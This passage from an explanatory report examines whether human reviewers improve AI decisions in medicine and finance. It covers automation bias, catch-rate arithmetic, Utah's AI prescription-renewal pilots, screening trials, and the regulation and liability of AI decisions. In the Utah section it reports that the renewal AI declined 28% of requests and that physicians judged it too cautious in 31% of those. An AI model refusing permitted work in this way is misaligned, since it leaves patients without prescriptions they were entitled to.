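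The low catch rates among clinicians support Green's premise, as does the European experiment in which professionals followed a discriminatory AI as readily as a fair one. His claim about legitimacy is harder to test, since nobody can observe which systems agencies would have rejected without the rule. Green still allows for human oversight, but he wants agencies to show, before they adopt an algorithm, that it suits the decision and that evidence supports the planned form of oversight. A hospital could apply the same standard by measuring its doctors' catch rate before relying on their approval.

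In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish describes how human supervisors can absorb the blame for failures they had little power to prevent. This protects the technology and its makers, much as the front of a car crumples to protect the driver. One of her cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed in 2009, killing 228 people. Ice had blocked the speed sensors and the autopilot disengaged, so pilots with little practice at flying by hand at that height had to handle a confusing situation. Public discussion nevertheless centred on the pilots' mistakes.

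The false diabetes diagnosis in London fits this pattern, since software wrote it but the NHS attributed it to an employee's error. Similarly, a doctor who has two minutes to approve a draft becomes responsible for every line when she signs it, although she didn't choose the software, set its error rate or decide how many drafts she would receive.

### Can a person make a good system worse?

A reviewer can also replace right answers with wrong ones. Let *a* be the share of cases the AI gets right, *c* the share of its errors that the reviewer corrects, and *o* the share of its right answers that she replaces or rejects. Then

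accuracy with a reviewer = *a*(1 − *o*) + (1 − *a*)*c*

The reviewer improves on the AI alone only if *c*/*o* is greater than *a*/(1 − *a*), where *c* is the share of the AI's errors she corrects, *o* is the share of its right answers she rejects, and *a* is the share of its answers that are right. If the AI is right 90% of the time, *c* must be more than nine times *o*. If it is right 99% of the time, *c* must be more than 99 times *o*.

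CORA improved the accuracy of the dermatologists who used it, but they still did worse than CORA alone. CORA was right in 87.5% of the 736 decisions, so to do better than it, they needed the share of its errors they corrected to be more than 7 times the share of its correct answers they replaced with wrong ones. They corrected 34% of its errors but ended with a wrong answer in 10% of the cases it had got right, a ratio of about 3.

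Goh and colleagues found a similar gap in their 2024 trial of 50 physicians. Physicians with access to GPT-4 had a median diagnostic reasoning score of 76%, compared with 74% for those without it, but GPT-4 alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians without it. The comparison somewhat favours the model, because the researchers wrote its prompt and the case writers had already done the work of picking out the relevant facts, which is a large part of a doctor's job.

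A second trial, *GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks* (Goh and colleagues, 2025), asked 92 physicians what to do next for a patient. Those with GPT-4 scored 6.5 points higher than those without it and took about two minutes longer per case. Their scores did not differ significantly from those of GPT-4 alone. Everett and colleagues' trial also found no advantage over the AI alone. Bokov, Panin and colleagues (2026), in *AI Consilium*, cite two meta-analyses from 2026 in which clinicians with a language model did better on average than clinicians without one on several diagnostic measures. The effect varied widely, and publication bias may have inflated it.

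*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments in many fields. On average, people with AI did better than people alone, but about a quarter of a standard deviation worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better. The losses were concentrated in tasks that involved making a decision. Combining the two tended to help when people were better than the AI and to hurt when the AI was better. In one experiment on detecting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time, the AI 73% and the two together 69%. In another, on identifying birds, people were right 81% of the time, the AI 73% and the two together 90%.

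Few of those experiments involved recent language models, because the search ended in mid-2023. The comparison is also demanding, since an organisation often doesn't know beforehand whether its staff or its AI is better.

Accuracy also counts every error equally. Suppose an AI alone makes 20 mistakes in 1,000 prescriptions, two of them fatal, while an AI with a doctor reviewing its work makes 30, none of them fatal. The review lowers accuracy but prevents two deaths. The evidence therefore supports removing the reviewer only where errors are about equally harmful, or where someone has measured which errors the reviewer catches.

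### Systems that already work with less review

Some decisions in medicine and finance already take effect without a person checking each one. In 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised IDx-DR, which examines photographs of the retina for damage caused by diabetes. Based on its result, a clinic either refers the patient to an eye specialist or tests again in 12 months, and no doctor has to interpret the images.

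Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues (2018) enrolled 900 people at ten primary care sites for the main trial. The system detected 87.2% of patients with more than mild disease (its sensitivity) and correctly cleared 90.7% of the others (its specificity). The FDA's announcement gives 87.4% and 89.5%. At the trial's rates, if 100 of 1,000 patients have more than mild disease, the system flags 87 of them and 84 of the others. A specialist then examines all 171. Nobody checks the other 829 results, 13 of which are wrong, until the next test.

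A regulator accepted IDx-DR, which misses about one case in eight, because a trial had measured that rate and patients would return for another test. IDx-DR is a narrow classifier with a few possible outputs, so the trial doesn't support letting a language model write an unreviewed eye report, in which any sentence could be false.

A radiologist read every mammogram in the Swedish MASAI trial of about 106,000 women, although the trial is often cited as an example of AI replacing radiologists. Swedish clinics normally have two radiologists read each mammogram. In the trial, AI scored the images for risk, and a second radiologist read only those with the highest score. With AI, radiologists did 44% fewer readings and found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under standard reading.

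Radiologists working with AI could still have missed more of the dangerous cancers, so the researchers also counted interval cancers, which appear between screenings. Those results came out in January 2026, almost five years after the trial began. There were 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without it, so AI-supported screening was at least no worse. The trial shows that AI can direct scarce human attention well when researchers can test its scores against confirmed diagnoses. A language model's stated confidence in its own summary hasn't passed a comparable test.

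Lenders go further and approve many loans automatically. Jansen, Nguyen and Shams found in *Rise of the Machines*, using a randomised experiment with about 140,000 car loan applications, that loans approved by an algorithm earned 10.2% more profit than those approved by people and defaulted less often. But profit is the lender's measure of success and doesn't show how many refused applicants would have repaid. The algorithm also worked from data in fixed fields, so the result doesn't cover lenders that use a language model to fill in those fields.

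Trading programs place orders too quickly for anyone to approve each one, so firms rely on preset limits and stop controls. Knight Capital, an American broker, did not have adequate controls on 1 August 2012. According to the Securities and Exchange Commission, faulty software sent more than four million orders while trying to fill 212 customer orders, and the firm lost over $460 million in about 45 minutes. Before the market opened, its systems had sent staff 97 emails that mentioned an error, but nobody acted on them. A working limit would have stopped the orders, just as a transfer limit would have stopped the cryptocurrency agent's mistaken payment, but a limit on amounts can't stop a false allergy.

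### The Utah prescription pilot

The closest test of delegating a medical decision to generative AI is in Utah, which waived some of its rules so that Doctronic, a health technology company, could use AI to renew prescriptions. The *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, 2026) runs for 12 months and covers 192 drugs.

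A patient proves her identity and photographs the pill bottle or label. The system checks Surescripts, a national prescription network, for a more recent prescription, then asks the patient about side effects, symptoms, allergies, other medicines and laboratory tests. If it determines that a renewal is appropriate, it sends the pharmacy an order for 30, 60 or 90 days. It can't start a drug, change a dose or renew a controlled substance. Unclear cases go to a physician, and the patient or the pharmacist can also request one.

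Physicians review less as the pilot goes on. Nolla Health follows a similar plan in a Utah pilot that began in October 2026 and writes new prescriptions for acne creams and gels, according to HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026).

| Pilot | Physician approves in advance | Physician reviews afterwards | Then |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctronic (renewals) | First 250 patients | Next 1,000 patients | 5–10% of renewals a month |
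| Nolla (acne) | First 100 patients | Next 400 patients | At least 10% of prescriptions a month |

Press accounts of the Doctronic terms vary. Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah* gives the first threshold as 250 prescriptions per drug class. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* describes a second phase in which the company samples 10% of cases, but the agreement requires physicians to review every decision for those 1,000 patients.

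Fierce Healthcare also reports that in the first five months, the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing physician agreed with 91% of those recommendations. When the first physician asked for more information, a second one reviewed the case. In 97% of cases, at least one physician considered the renewal appropriate. The AI did not approve the other 28% of requests, and physicians thought it had been too cautious in 31% of those.

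For every 100 requests, the AI recommended about 72 renewals. The first physician questioned six or seven of them, and about two had neither physician's support. Without advance review, all 72 would have gone to the pharmacy. Most of the disagreements may be harmless. In *Healthcare AI*, a presentation to the licensing board, Utah officials reported that physicians agreed with the AI as often as with each other, and that disagreements generally carried mild risk.

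But the reviewers worked for Doctronic, and they judged each renewal on the information the AI had gathered. If a patient forgot to mention a new medicine, or the AI recorded her answer wrongly, the physician would have seen the same flawed history and might well have agreed. In May the state considered requiring access to patients' existing health records, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026). The state later listed better use of those records among the pilot's improvements and has begun an independent evaluation.

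About three months into the pilot, the state had received no report of a serious safety incident, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, but it also had no robust evidence of benefit. A clinician had authorised every renewal, so the safety record reflects the work of both the AI and the clinician. The record is also short, and even 250 patients without a serious error would be compatible with a true error rate of up to about 1.2%. One of Doctronic's founders has said that the company can "tune the system" to approve more requests. If it does, the results from the more cautious version will no longer apply.

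The Utah Medical Licensing Board asked the state in April to suspend the pilot immediately. The Utah Department of Commerce (2026) replied that a physician was still reviewing every refill. That reply addresses the immediate concern but not the objection to the pilot's later phases. The American College of Physicians opposes any renewal that a physician doesn't review at the time, partly because a refill request can be a chance to notice that a patient's condition is getting worse. A system could miss this even if it correctly decided whether each prescription should continue.

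The agreement also deals with the problem Elish described. The state won't take licensing action against a clinician merely because her name is on the AI's renewals, provided she has no direct contact with the patient. Patients can still sue the company. The agreement protects the clinician from blame for decisions she didn't make, but patients can no longer assume from a clinician's name on a prescription that a person considered their case. Nolla's prescriptions will also carry a clinician's name, although no person writes them.

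Utah's newer agreements are stricter in some ways. August AI's renewal pilot will start with lower-risk drugs from a list of about 148, according to FOX 13 News' *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators*. HealthDay reports that the company needs written approval before it can reduce human oversight. In a separate pilot for psychiatric prescriptions, the Utah Department of Commerce requires the AI to pass a patient to a clinician immediately if it detects suicidal thoughts, signs of mania or pregnancy.

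### When the only reviewer is the person who asked

Consumer chatbots have no such arrangement. They only inform and leave the decision to the user, but a user who can't judge an answer about chest pain or a pension may simply follow it, and then the AI has in effect made the decision. *Clinical AI Has Boomed* (Handler, 2026) summarises a Stanford-Harvard review that raises this concern about health chatbots and notes that few studies track whether they improve patients' health.

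*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) tested 1,298 people in Britain on written medical scenarios. Three language models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases when given the scenarios directly. People who used the same models did so in fewer than 34.5% of cases, and they were no better at choosing where to seek care than people who used their usual methods, such as a web search. Users often left out important details, and they didn't always pick the right suggestion from those the model offered. The models dated from 2024, and newer ones may ask better questions. Still, a high score for a model tested alone doesn't show that its users will make good decisions.

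In 2025, American doctors described a 60-year-old man who had replaced the salt in his diet with sodium bromide after consulting ChatGPT. He took it for three months, became paranoid and spent three weeks in hospital with bromide poisoning. The doctors never saw his conversation, so they couldn't tell whether ChatGPT had recommended eating bromide or he had misunderstood an answer about something else. A pharmacist would probably have asked why he wanted the bromide.

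Financial questions have the same weakness. In 2025, the British consumer organisation Which? asked several chatbots how to invest an annual allowance of £25,000 in an ISA, a tax-free savings account. The limit was £20,000, but ChatGPT and Copilot accepted the false figure. A user who made the same mistake would have been the only person reviewing the answer, and could have broken the tax rules by following it.

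Requiring a professional to approve every answer would end these services, including for people who can't afford a doctor or an adviser. A developer can instead pass dangerous cases to a person, as the Utah psychiatric pilot does, and keep the chatbot from acting on its own advice. A bank might let its chatbot explain a pension transfer but require an employee to approve the transfer.

### When monitoring can replace approval

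The harm formula suggests that for monitoring to suit a decision, errors must be rare enough or do little enough harm to accept, and someone must notice quickly if they increase. Five conditions follow.

For a decision to go ahead without a person's approval, the task has to be narrow enough for tests to cover the kinds of error that will occur in use. The organisation must have measured the rate of major errors on its own cases, before any reviewer corrected them. The outcome should be reversible or the loss capped. Feedback has to arrive before the same fault affects many more people. Anyone affected must be able to reach a person with the authority to change the result, which also keeps someone answerable.

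| | Narrow task | Measured errors | Reversible outcome | Prompt feedback | Route of appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eye screening | Yes | Yes | Not if missed disease progresses | Often only at the next test | Yes, an eye specialist |
| Automated credit | Yes | Defaults, but not wrongful refusals | Often | Months, or never for a refusal | Depends on the lender |
| Algorithmic trading | Yes | Varies by firm | No, but limits cap the loss | Seconds | Within the firm |
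| Utah renewals | The decision, but not the interview | Only with a physician's review so far | Depends on the drug | Depends on the drug | Yes, a physician |
| Consumer chatbots | No | Not for most questions | Depends on the advice | Often none | Usually none |

An organisation needs about 3,000 cases in a row without a serious error to show with 95% confidence that such errors occur in fewer than one case in 1,000. Doctronic's first two phases cover 1,250 patients. Even with no serious errors, they could rule out only a rate above about one in 400. That may be enough for allergy tablets but not for apixaban, a blood thinner on the pilot's list. Taking it when it is no longer safe can cause serious bleeding, and stopping it wrongly can lead to a stroke.

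Monitoring also depends on the catch rate. Suppose a system issues 2,000 renewals a month, ten of them wrong, and a physician who catches half of all errors reviews a random 10%. She has a 5% chance of finding each wrong renewal, and so a 60% chance of finding none that month. If a software update raises the number of wrong renewals to 100, she will find about five and probably notice that something has changed, but by then most of the 100 patients will already have their medicine.

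The American College of Physicians would reject these conditions for prescriptions, because it wants a physician to review each renewal at the time. Public Citizen (2026), a consumer advocacy group, denies that renewal is a low-risk administrative task. Developers may find the conditions too strict. Doctronic's co-founder Adam Oskowitz called its AI "infinitely safer than a human doctor", according to Becker's Hospital Review, and the company notes in its proposal that all but five of Utah's counties are short of primary care doctors in at least some areas. If patients would realistically go without medicine if AI didn't renew it, requiring thousands of error-free cases leaves some of them untreated. That argument is stronger for a patient who has run out of blood pressure tablets in a rural county than for one whose own doctor could renew them the same day.

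Green would probably object that the conditions take the decision itself for granted. A credit system could meet all five and still charge people from poor neighbourhoods more because they default more often. Having an officer approve each loan wouldn't solve this either, because an officer who sees one file at a time can't decide whether the lender should price loans this way.

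## What does the law require, and who is liable?

Few laws mention hallucinations. Most of the rules that apply to them depend on how the AI output is used in a decision. These rules are usually lightest when the output only informs a professional, and strictest when software makes the decision alone or takes action. Lawmakers often set lighter rules when a human reviews the output, but they rarely require evidence that the reviewer catches errors.

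### Records and summaries

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 sets its strictest requirements for systems it classes as high-risk. In finance, these include systems that assess whether a person is creditworthy and systems that assess risk or set prices for life and health insurance. Fraud detection is exempt, and the Act's list of high-risk uses doesn't mention trading or investment advice. In medicine, an AI system is usually high-risk if it is a medical device, or a safety component of one, that an outside body must assess before sale. That covers most software intended to inform diagnosis or treatment. Emergency triage systems are listed separately.

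For listed uses such as credit, the Act can exempt a system from the high-risk class if it only prepares material for someone else's assessment. The exemption doesn't apply if the system profiles people, that is, automatically evaluates things like their health or finances. Software that copies figures from payslips into a summary might qualify, while software that judges whether the applicant can afford the loan would not. But the copying software can also invent an income of $84,000, and that figure can decide the application.

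None of the high-risk duties applies yet. The National Law Review reports that an amendment in force since 27 July 2026 moved the start date for credit assessment and other listed uses from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI in medical devices and other regulated products, the date is now 2 August 2028, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. A grace period can also cover systems already on the market by then, generally until their design changes significantly.

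The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) already requires personal data, including medical records, to be accurate and gives people a right to have errors corrected. The patient with the false penicillin allergy could use that right, but only if she found out about the entry.

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lists patient summaries and discharge papers among the functions that can fall outside its medical device regulations. England's health service is stricter about AI scribes. Under its 2025 guidance, software that summarises a consultation, instead of just transcribing it, is likely to count as a medical device.

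### Recommendations to a professional

American law exempts some decision-support software from device regulation if a clinician can check its reasoning. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), guidance issued on 29 January, explains the four conditions that the software must meet:

- It doesn't analyse medical images or signals, such as a heart tracing.
- It works with medical information, such as symptoms, test results or clinical guidelines.
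- It supports a health professional's decision without replacing or directing her judgement.
- It lets her independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that she doesn't rely primarily on the software.

The first condition keeps scan readers and the automated eye-screening system IDx-DR under device regulation. The fourth condition is the hardest to meet for a language model that suggests treatments. The FDA recommends that developers describe in plain language how they built and validated the software, identify its sources, and tell the clinician about missing or unexpected data in the patient's case.

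Software for urgent decisions fails the fourth condition because the clinician is unlikely to have time to review anything. For example, a tool that estimates a patient's long-term risk of heart disease may be exempt, but one that predicts a heart attack in the next 24 hours is not. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) notes that the FDA still hasn't explained when a decision counts as time-critical.

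Software that gives only one recommendation fails the third condition, but under the guidance, the FDA doesn't intend to enforce device requirements if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. A clinician who receives a single recommendation has fewer options to compare, so her role moves closer to approving the software's choice.

The FDA links automation bias to urgency, but clinicians also followed wrong advice in experiments that gave them several minutes per case. The dermatologists who used CORA abandoned right answers even though they could read the cited passages. Being able to review the basis of a recommendation is therefore weak evidence that a clinician will catch an error in it. The FDA comes closest to addressing this problem when it notes that developers may "in some cases" need usability testing to show that their design meets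 the fourth condition.

The exemption doesn't cover software that advises patients, which is still a device under the FDA's reading of the law. Whether a general chatbot is a device depends largely on what its developer intends it for, and a developer can disclaim medical use even if millions of people ask the chatbot about their symptoms.

In the EU, Article 14 of the AI Act will require developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The current text, in the European Commission's *Article 14*, requires that overseers be able to understand the system's limits, interpret, disregard or reverse its output, and stop the system. They must also be able to "remain aware" of automation bias, particularly when the system makes recommendations. A separate article requires the organisation using the system to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training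 and authority.

*Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) questions whether the Act should focus on awareness of automation bias. It argues that the Act puts most of the responsibility on the developer, although the bias also depends on where and how people use the system. A developer can put a warning on the screen, but the hospital decides how long a doctor has to check a draft. The paper proposes that the technical standards accompanying the Act draw on research into how people work with AI. The trial of AI-trained physicians supports the paper's doubts about awareness, since 20 hours of training didn't prevent automation bias.

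Article 14 is stricter for certain remote biometric identification systems, such as facial recognition. At least two competent people must separately verify a match before anyone acts on it. The Act has no such requirement for a loan refusal or a diagnosis.

### When a score counts as the decision

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal effects on them or affects them in a similarly significant way. A lender might try to avoid this rule by having an employee make the final decision. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) limited this workaround in a case about SCHUFA, a German company that calculates credit scores.

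A lender refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA. She asked SCHUFA to send her the data it held on her and to delete entries she believed were wrong. SCHUFA gave her the score and a broad outline of its method but kept the factors and their weights secret. It also argued that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

The CJEU's *Case C‑634/21* (2023) sets out three conditions for Article 22 of the GDPR to apply. The first is that there must be a decision. The GDPR doesn't define the word, but its introductory text extends it to "a measure" that significantly affects someone. The Court interpreted "decision" broadly enough to include a calculated probability that a person will repay a loan.

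Second, the decision must rest solely on automated processing. SCHUFA's score easily met this condition because software calculated it by profiling, without human involvement.

Third, the decision must affect the person significantly. According to the German court that referred the case, an insufficient score led banks to refuse a consumer's application in almost all cases. Since the banks drew "strongly" on the score, the Court concluded that the score itself affected the applicant significantly.

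The Court also reasoned that if only the bank's refusal counted as the decision, the applicant couldn't get the explanation she is entitled to under the GDPR. SCHUFA wouldn't have to explain its scoring, because it wouldn't be the decision-maker, and the bank couldn't explain it, because it generally doesn't know how SCHUFA calculates the score.

The ruling treats a score as an automated decision if the lender relies on it heavily. Such decisions are prohibited unless the person has explicitly consented, a law with suitable safeguards authorises them, or they are necessary for a contract. Under the consent and contract exceptions, the person must at least be able to obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. The Court left the German court to decide whether German law validly authorised SCHUFA's scoring.

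Verfassungsblog (2023) notes that the dispute was over the first condition, and that the Court relied on the referring court's account of how banks use the scores. The outcome could therefore differ for a lender whose officers often depart from the score.

If a language model recommends refusing a loan and the officer nearly always agrees, the recommendation could count as the decision under the same reasoning. It is less clear whether that reasoning would cover a summary that misstates the applicant's income, which can determine the result just as surely but contains no recommendation for the officer to follow. Frequent agreement also does not prove that the officer's review is poor, because an officer might follow a good system 98% of the time and correct every error in the other 2%.

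Britain has since loosened its version of Article 22. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 lets companies make more decisions automatically, though stricter limits remain for sensitive data such as health records. People must still be able to contest the result and obtain human intervention. A decision counts as solely automated if it has no "meaningful human involvement", and an officer who approves files without opening them would not seem to meet that standard. The Act sets no minimum review time or share of errors that a reviewer must catch for their involvement to count as meaningful.

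### Refusals of care and credit

California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, prohibits health insurers from using software to deny, delay or modify care on grounds of medical necessity. A licensed physician or another competent health professional must decide whether care is medically necessary after considering the patient's history and circumstances. Insurers must also periodically review the software's performance and outcomes, but the law doesn't require them to measure how often the professional corrects it.

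A person can formally satisfy such a law by signing a decision after little review. ProPublica reported in 2023 that doctors at the insurer Cigna had denied more than 300,000 claims over two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna disputed the account. Its software matched diagnoses with approved tests and procedures and was not a language model, but the case shows how fast a person can approve denials generated by software.

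The best-known lawsuit over algorithmic denials of coverage is against UnitedHealth, the largest American health insurer. Families of deceased patients sued in November 2023 over nH Predict, an algorithm that estimates how long a patient will need care after leaving hospital. They allege that the company used these estimates to override doctors' judgement and cut off care. UnitedHealth says the tool is a guide and doesn't make coverage decisions.

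The complaint alleges an error rate of about 90%, based on how often patients won when they appealed a denial. It also says that only about 0.2% of policyholders appeal. People with strong cases are more likely to appeal, so the error rate across all denials could be much lower. It could still be substantial, since many patients who were too ill to appeal may also have had strong cases.

In February 2025, a federal judge in Minnesota dismissed most of the claims against UnitedHealth but let two proceed, for breach of contract and of the related duty of good faith. UnitedHealth had told members in its plan documents that clinical staff and physicians would make coverage decisions, so the court could examine whether the company kept that promise. The case then moved to the exchange of evidence. The court does not appear to have ruled yet on whether the algorithm in effect made the decisions.

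When American lenders refuse an application, Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, requires them to notify the applicant within 30 days of receiving the complete application. The notice must either give the specific main reasons or tell the applicant that she can request them. The reasons must accurately describe the factors the lender considered, whatever technology it used. Saying only that she failed to reach a qualifying score isn't enough.

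A notice that cites missed payments the model invented breaks this rule. A false input is harder to detect. Suppose the model misreads an applicant's monthly income of $6,000 as $5,000, and the lender refuses her for "insufficient income". The notice accurately describes the lender's reasoning, but it doesn't have to state the figure, so she may assume that the lender has a high threshold. Printing the income next to the reason would let her spot the error.

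### Systems that act

American bank regulators issued new guidance on models in 2026 that doesn't cover generative AI. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, announced it on 17 April in *Model Risk Management* (2026), and shares it with the Federal Reserve and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation. It replaces the 2011 guidance, which had been the main reference for testing bank models. It sets no enforceable standards, and regulators won't criticise a bank for failing to follow it.

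The guidance does not cover generative or agentic AI because the agencies consider them new and fast-changing. If a bank uses a language model to read payslips and a conventional model to calculate a credit score, the guidance covers only the conventional model, although a false income would enter the process through the language model.

The OCC partly filled this gap on 4 November 2026 with a framework for its examiners, which uses the term "Super Intelligence" for AI, following a presidential order. OCC (2026) advises examiners that controls could become stricter as the possible consequences of a failure grow, however simple the technology is. For example, a basic rule-based program that can start payments may be riskier than a sophisticated model that only drafts internal documents. This is close to the principle that harm depends on where in the decision the output is used.

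Examiners may also consider whether the bank can reverse an action, according to Greenberg Traurig's *OCC Issues AI Supervisory Framework For Generative And Agentic Systems* (2026). The lowest of the framework's four illustrative risk tiers is for tools under full human control that handle no sensitive data, and the highest is for partly or fully autonomous systems with a large effect on customers or the bank's finances. National Law Review's *OCC's New AI Supervisory Framework* lists controls that banks should consider, including human approval for consequential decisions, tests of whether controls work, and records detailed enough to reconstruct what an AI system did.

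The OCC's framework creates no new requirements. Mayer Brown's *The OCC’s Supervisory Framework For “Super Intelligence* (2026) describes its language as largely permissive, with many statements about what a bank "may" or "could" do. Examiners can still pressure banks through their questions. In October, Reuters reported, citing unnamed sources, that the three agencies were asking banks what limits they place on AI agents, whether people remain involved in important decisions and how the bank would shut an agent down (Khaleej Times, *Banking watchdogs ramp up AI scrutiny as stability fears mount, sources say*, 2026).

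Brokers must follow the rules of FINRA, the industry's own regulator. Its existing rules on supervising staff and communications apply whether a person or a machine does the work. Its 2026 oversight report adds more specific advice on generative AI. According to Debevoise's *FINRA’s 2026 Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025), this includes keeping logs of prompts and outputs, recording which model version the firm used and when, and having people regularly check for errors. If a customer complains about a false statement, the logs could show whether it came from the model or an employee.

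FINRA's *Emerging Trend in GenAI* lists AI agents acting without human validation and approval as a risk. FINRA's *GenAI* suggests firms consider where to put a person in the process and how to restrict what an agent can do. FINRA doesn't specify which actions need approval, so each firm has to decide.

### Who answers for the harm

A patient who sues a doctor for negligence generally must show that the doctor was less careful than a reasonable doctor would have been and that this caused an injury. A hospital is usually liable for its employees' negligence. It can also be at fault itself, for example if it buys an AI tool without checking it or gives staff no time to review the tool's drafts. A developer may be liable for a defective product or for failing to warn of known risks.

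Suppose the patient with the false penicillin allergy gets a less effective antibiotic for her pneumonia and spends an extra week in hospital. She could argue that the doctor who signed the note should have remembered that nobody had mentioned an allergy. The doctor could reply that the clinic allowed two minutes per note. The clinic could blame the developer, whose software added the allergy, and the developer could cite a contract that requires a clinician to check every draft.

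American liability law often favours the developer. Courts have disagreed about whether software is a "product" under product liability law. Under the learned intermediary doctrine, which courts developed mainly for prescription drugs, a manufacturer can often meet its duty to warn by informing the doctor instead of the patient. If courts extend this doctrine to clinical AI, a clear warning about hallucinations could protect the developer even if few doctors can act on it. Contracts can also shift the cost between the hospital and the developer, though they don't bind the patient.

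The Federation of State Medical Boards, which represents the boards that license American doctors, said in 2024 that a physician who chooses to use AI is responsible for responding appropriately to its recommendations and accountable for any harm. It also said that physicians should be able to give a reason for following the AI's advice and to document their reason for departing from it. The position guides licensing boards and doesn't decide malpractice cases, but lawyers can cite it as evidence of what the profession expects.

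There are good arguments for this position. The patient has one identifiable person to hold responsible, and a doctor who risks her licence has a reason to reject a careless tool. The physician is often the only person involved who has examined the patient.

The main objection is that the duty can be impossible to perform, as the low rate at which junior clinicians catch AI errors suggests. The physician then becomes what Elish calls a "moral crumple zone", a person blamed for a failure they had little control over.

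The negligence standard could also leave the patient without compensation. If most careful doctors would miss a plausible but wrong dose from the software, a doctor who misses it may not have been negligent. If the developer also gave an adequate warning, it may not be liable either, even if nobody disputes that the software made the error.

Putting all the liability on the reviewer can also direct money to a less effective remedy. Suppose, with invented figures, that a clinic produces 20,000 AI notes a year, 1% contain a major hallucination, and doctors catch half of those, leaving 100 errors. If an extra minute of review per note raised the catch rate to 60%, it would remove 20 errors and take 333 hours. If the developer could halve the hallucination rate for $10,000, that would remove 50 errors. A developer that never pays for these errors has less reason to spend the $10,000.

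Fear of liability may not make doctors more willing to overrule AI either. In 2021, Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer asked 2,000 American adults to judge hypothetical physicians as jurors would. Physicians who accepted an AI's advice to give standard care reduced their risk of liability. When the AI recommended non-standard care, physicians who rejected it and gave standard care got no similar protection. The results suggest that agreeing with the AI can be legally safer, although the participants were reacting to short written cases, while real jurors hear expert witnesses and a judge's instructions.

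The EU has moved some of the risk to developers. Its revised Product Liability Directive covers software, including AI, placed on the market after 9 December 2026. An injured person has to prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the developer was careless. If technical complexity makes the defect or its causal role excessively difficult to prove, a court can presume it once the claimant shows that it is likely.

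The directive covers death, injury and damage to certain property and data, but not purely financial loss. It would help a patient harmed because an AI system gave the wrong dose, but not an applicant refused a mortgage because the system misstated her income. The applicant might have a claim under the GDPR if the lender broke that law. The European Commission withdrew a separate proposal on AI liability in 2025, which leaves other fault-based claims mostly to national law.

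In finance, the institution is usually the first to be liable to the customer. When Air Canada's chatbot invented a discount, the airline argued that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. A Canadian tribunal rejected this in 2024 and ordered the airline to pay, because the airline was responsible for everything on its website. The ruling doesn't bind other courts, but a bank would find it hard to use the same argument if its chatbot invented a fee waiver. Likewise, an American lender that sends a false reason for refusing credit can't avoid liability by blaming its software supplier, though it may be able to recover the cost from that supplier.

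### A reviewer's presence or proof that review works

The rules differ in how much they require beyond having a person involved.

| Rule | Output covered | Person's role | Must anyone show that review works? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 14 (not yet applicable) | High-risk systems | Understand, override and stop the system | Oversight must be "effective", but no catch rate is set |
| GDPR, Article 22 | Solely automated decisions, including decisive scores | Intervene when the affected person asks | No |
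| FDA guidance | Recommendations to clinicians | Able to review the basis | Usability testing in some cases |
| California SB 1120 | Insurers' refusals of care | Make the decision | No, only periodic review of the software |
| Regulation B | Refusals of credit | None required | No, but the reasons must be accurate |
| OCC framework | Generative and agentic AI in banks | Approve consequential decisions | Tests of controls suggested, not required |
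| FINRA report | Generative AI at brokers | Check outputs regularly for errors | Validation suggested, not required |

The binding rules mostly require that a reviewer be present or have an opportunity to review. An insurer can comply with SB 1120, for example, without knowing what share of errors its physicians catch. The advice that comes closest to requiring proof that reviewers catch errors is in non-binding guidance.

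Article 14 could become an exception if regulators or courts interpret "effectively overseen" as requiring evidence that oversight works, and if the technical standards specify tests with planted errors. A lender would then have to show, for instance, that its officers notice altered incomes in a sample of files. The law wouldn't need to set the same minimum catch rate for every use, because a system that rarely makes serious errors needs less stringent review than one that makes them often.

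Regulation B depends less on the reviewer because it requires accurate reasons, which give the applicant some chance to find an error herself. This works best for facts she knows, such as her income, and less well for a diagnosis or an error in her favour.

Current liability law can discourage institutions from testing how often their staff catch AI errors. If a hospital finds that its doctors catch only 20% of planted errors and keeps using the tool unchanged, an injured patient's lawyer could use the result to show that the hospital knew about the danger. A hospital that never ran the test would have no such result to disclose, though it could still face a claim for failing to check. A 2005 US federal act already protects some safety information from use in lawsuits if hospitals report it to a patient safety organisation. Lawmakers could extend similar protection to these tests while still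 requiring hospitals to give regulators the results.
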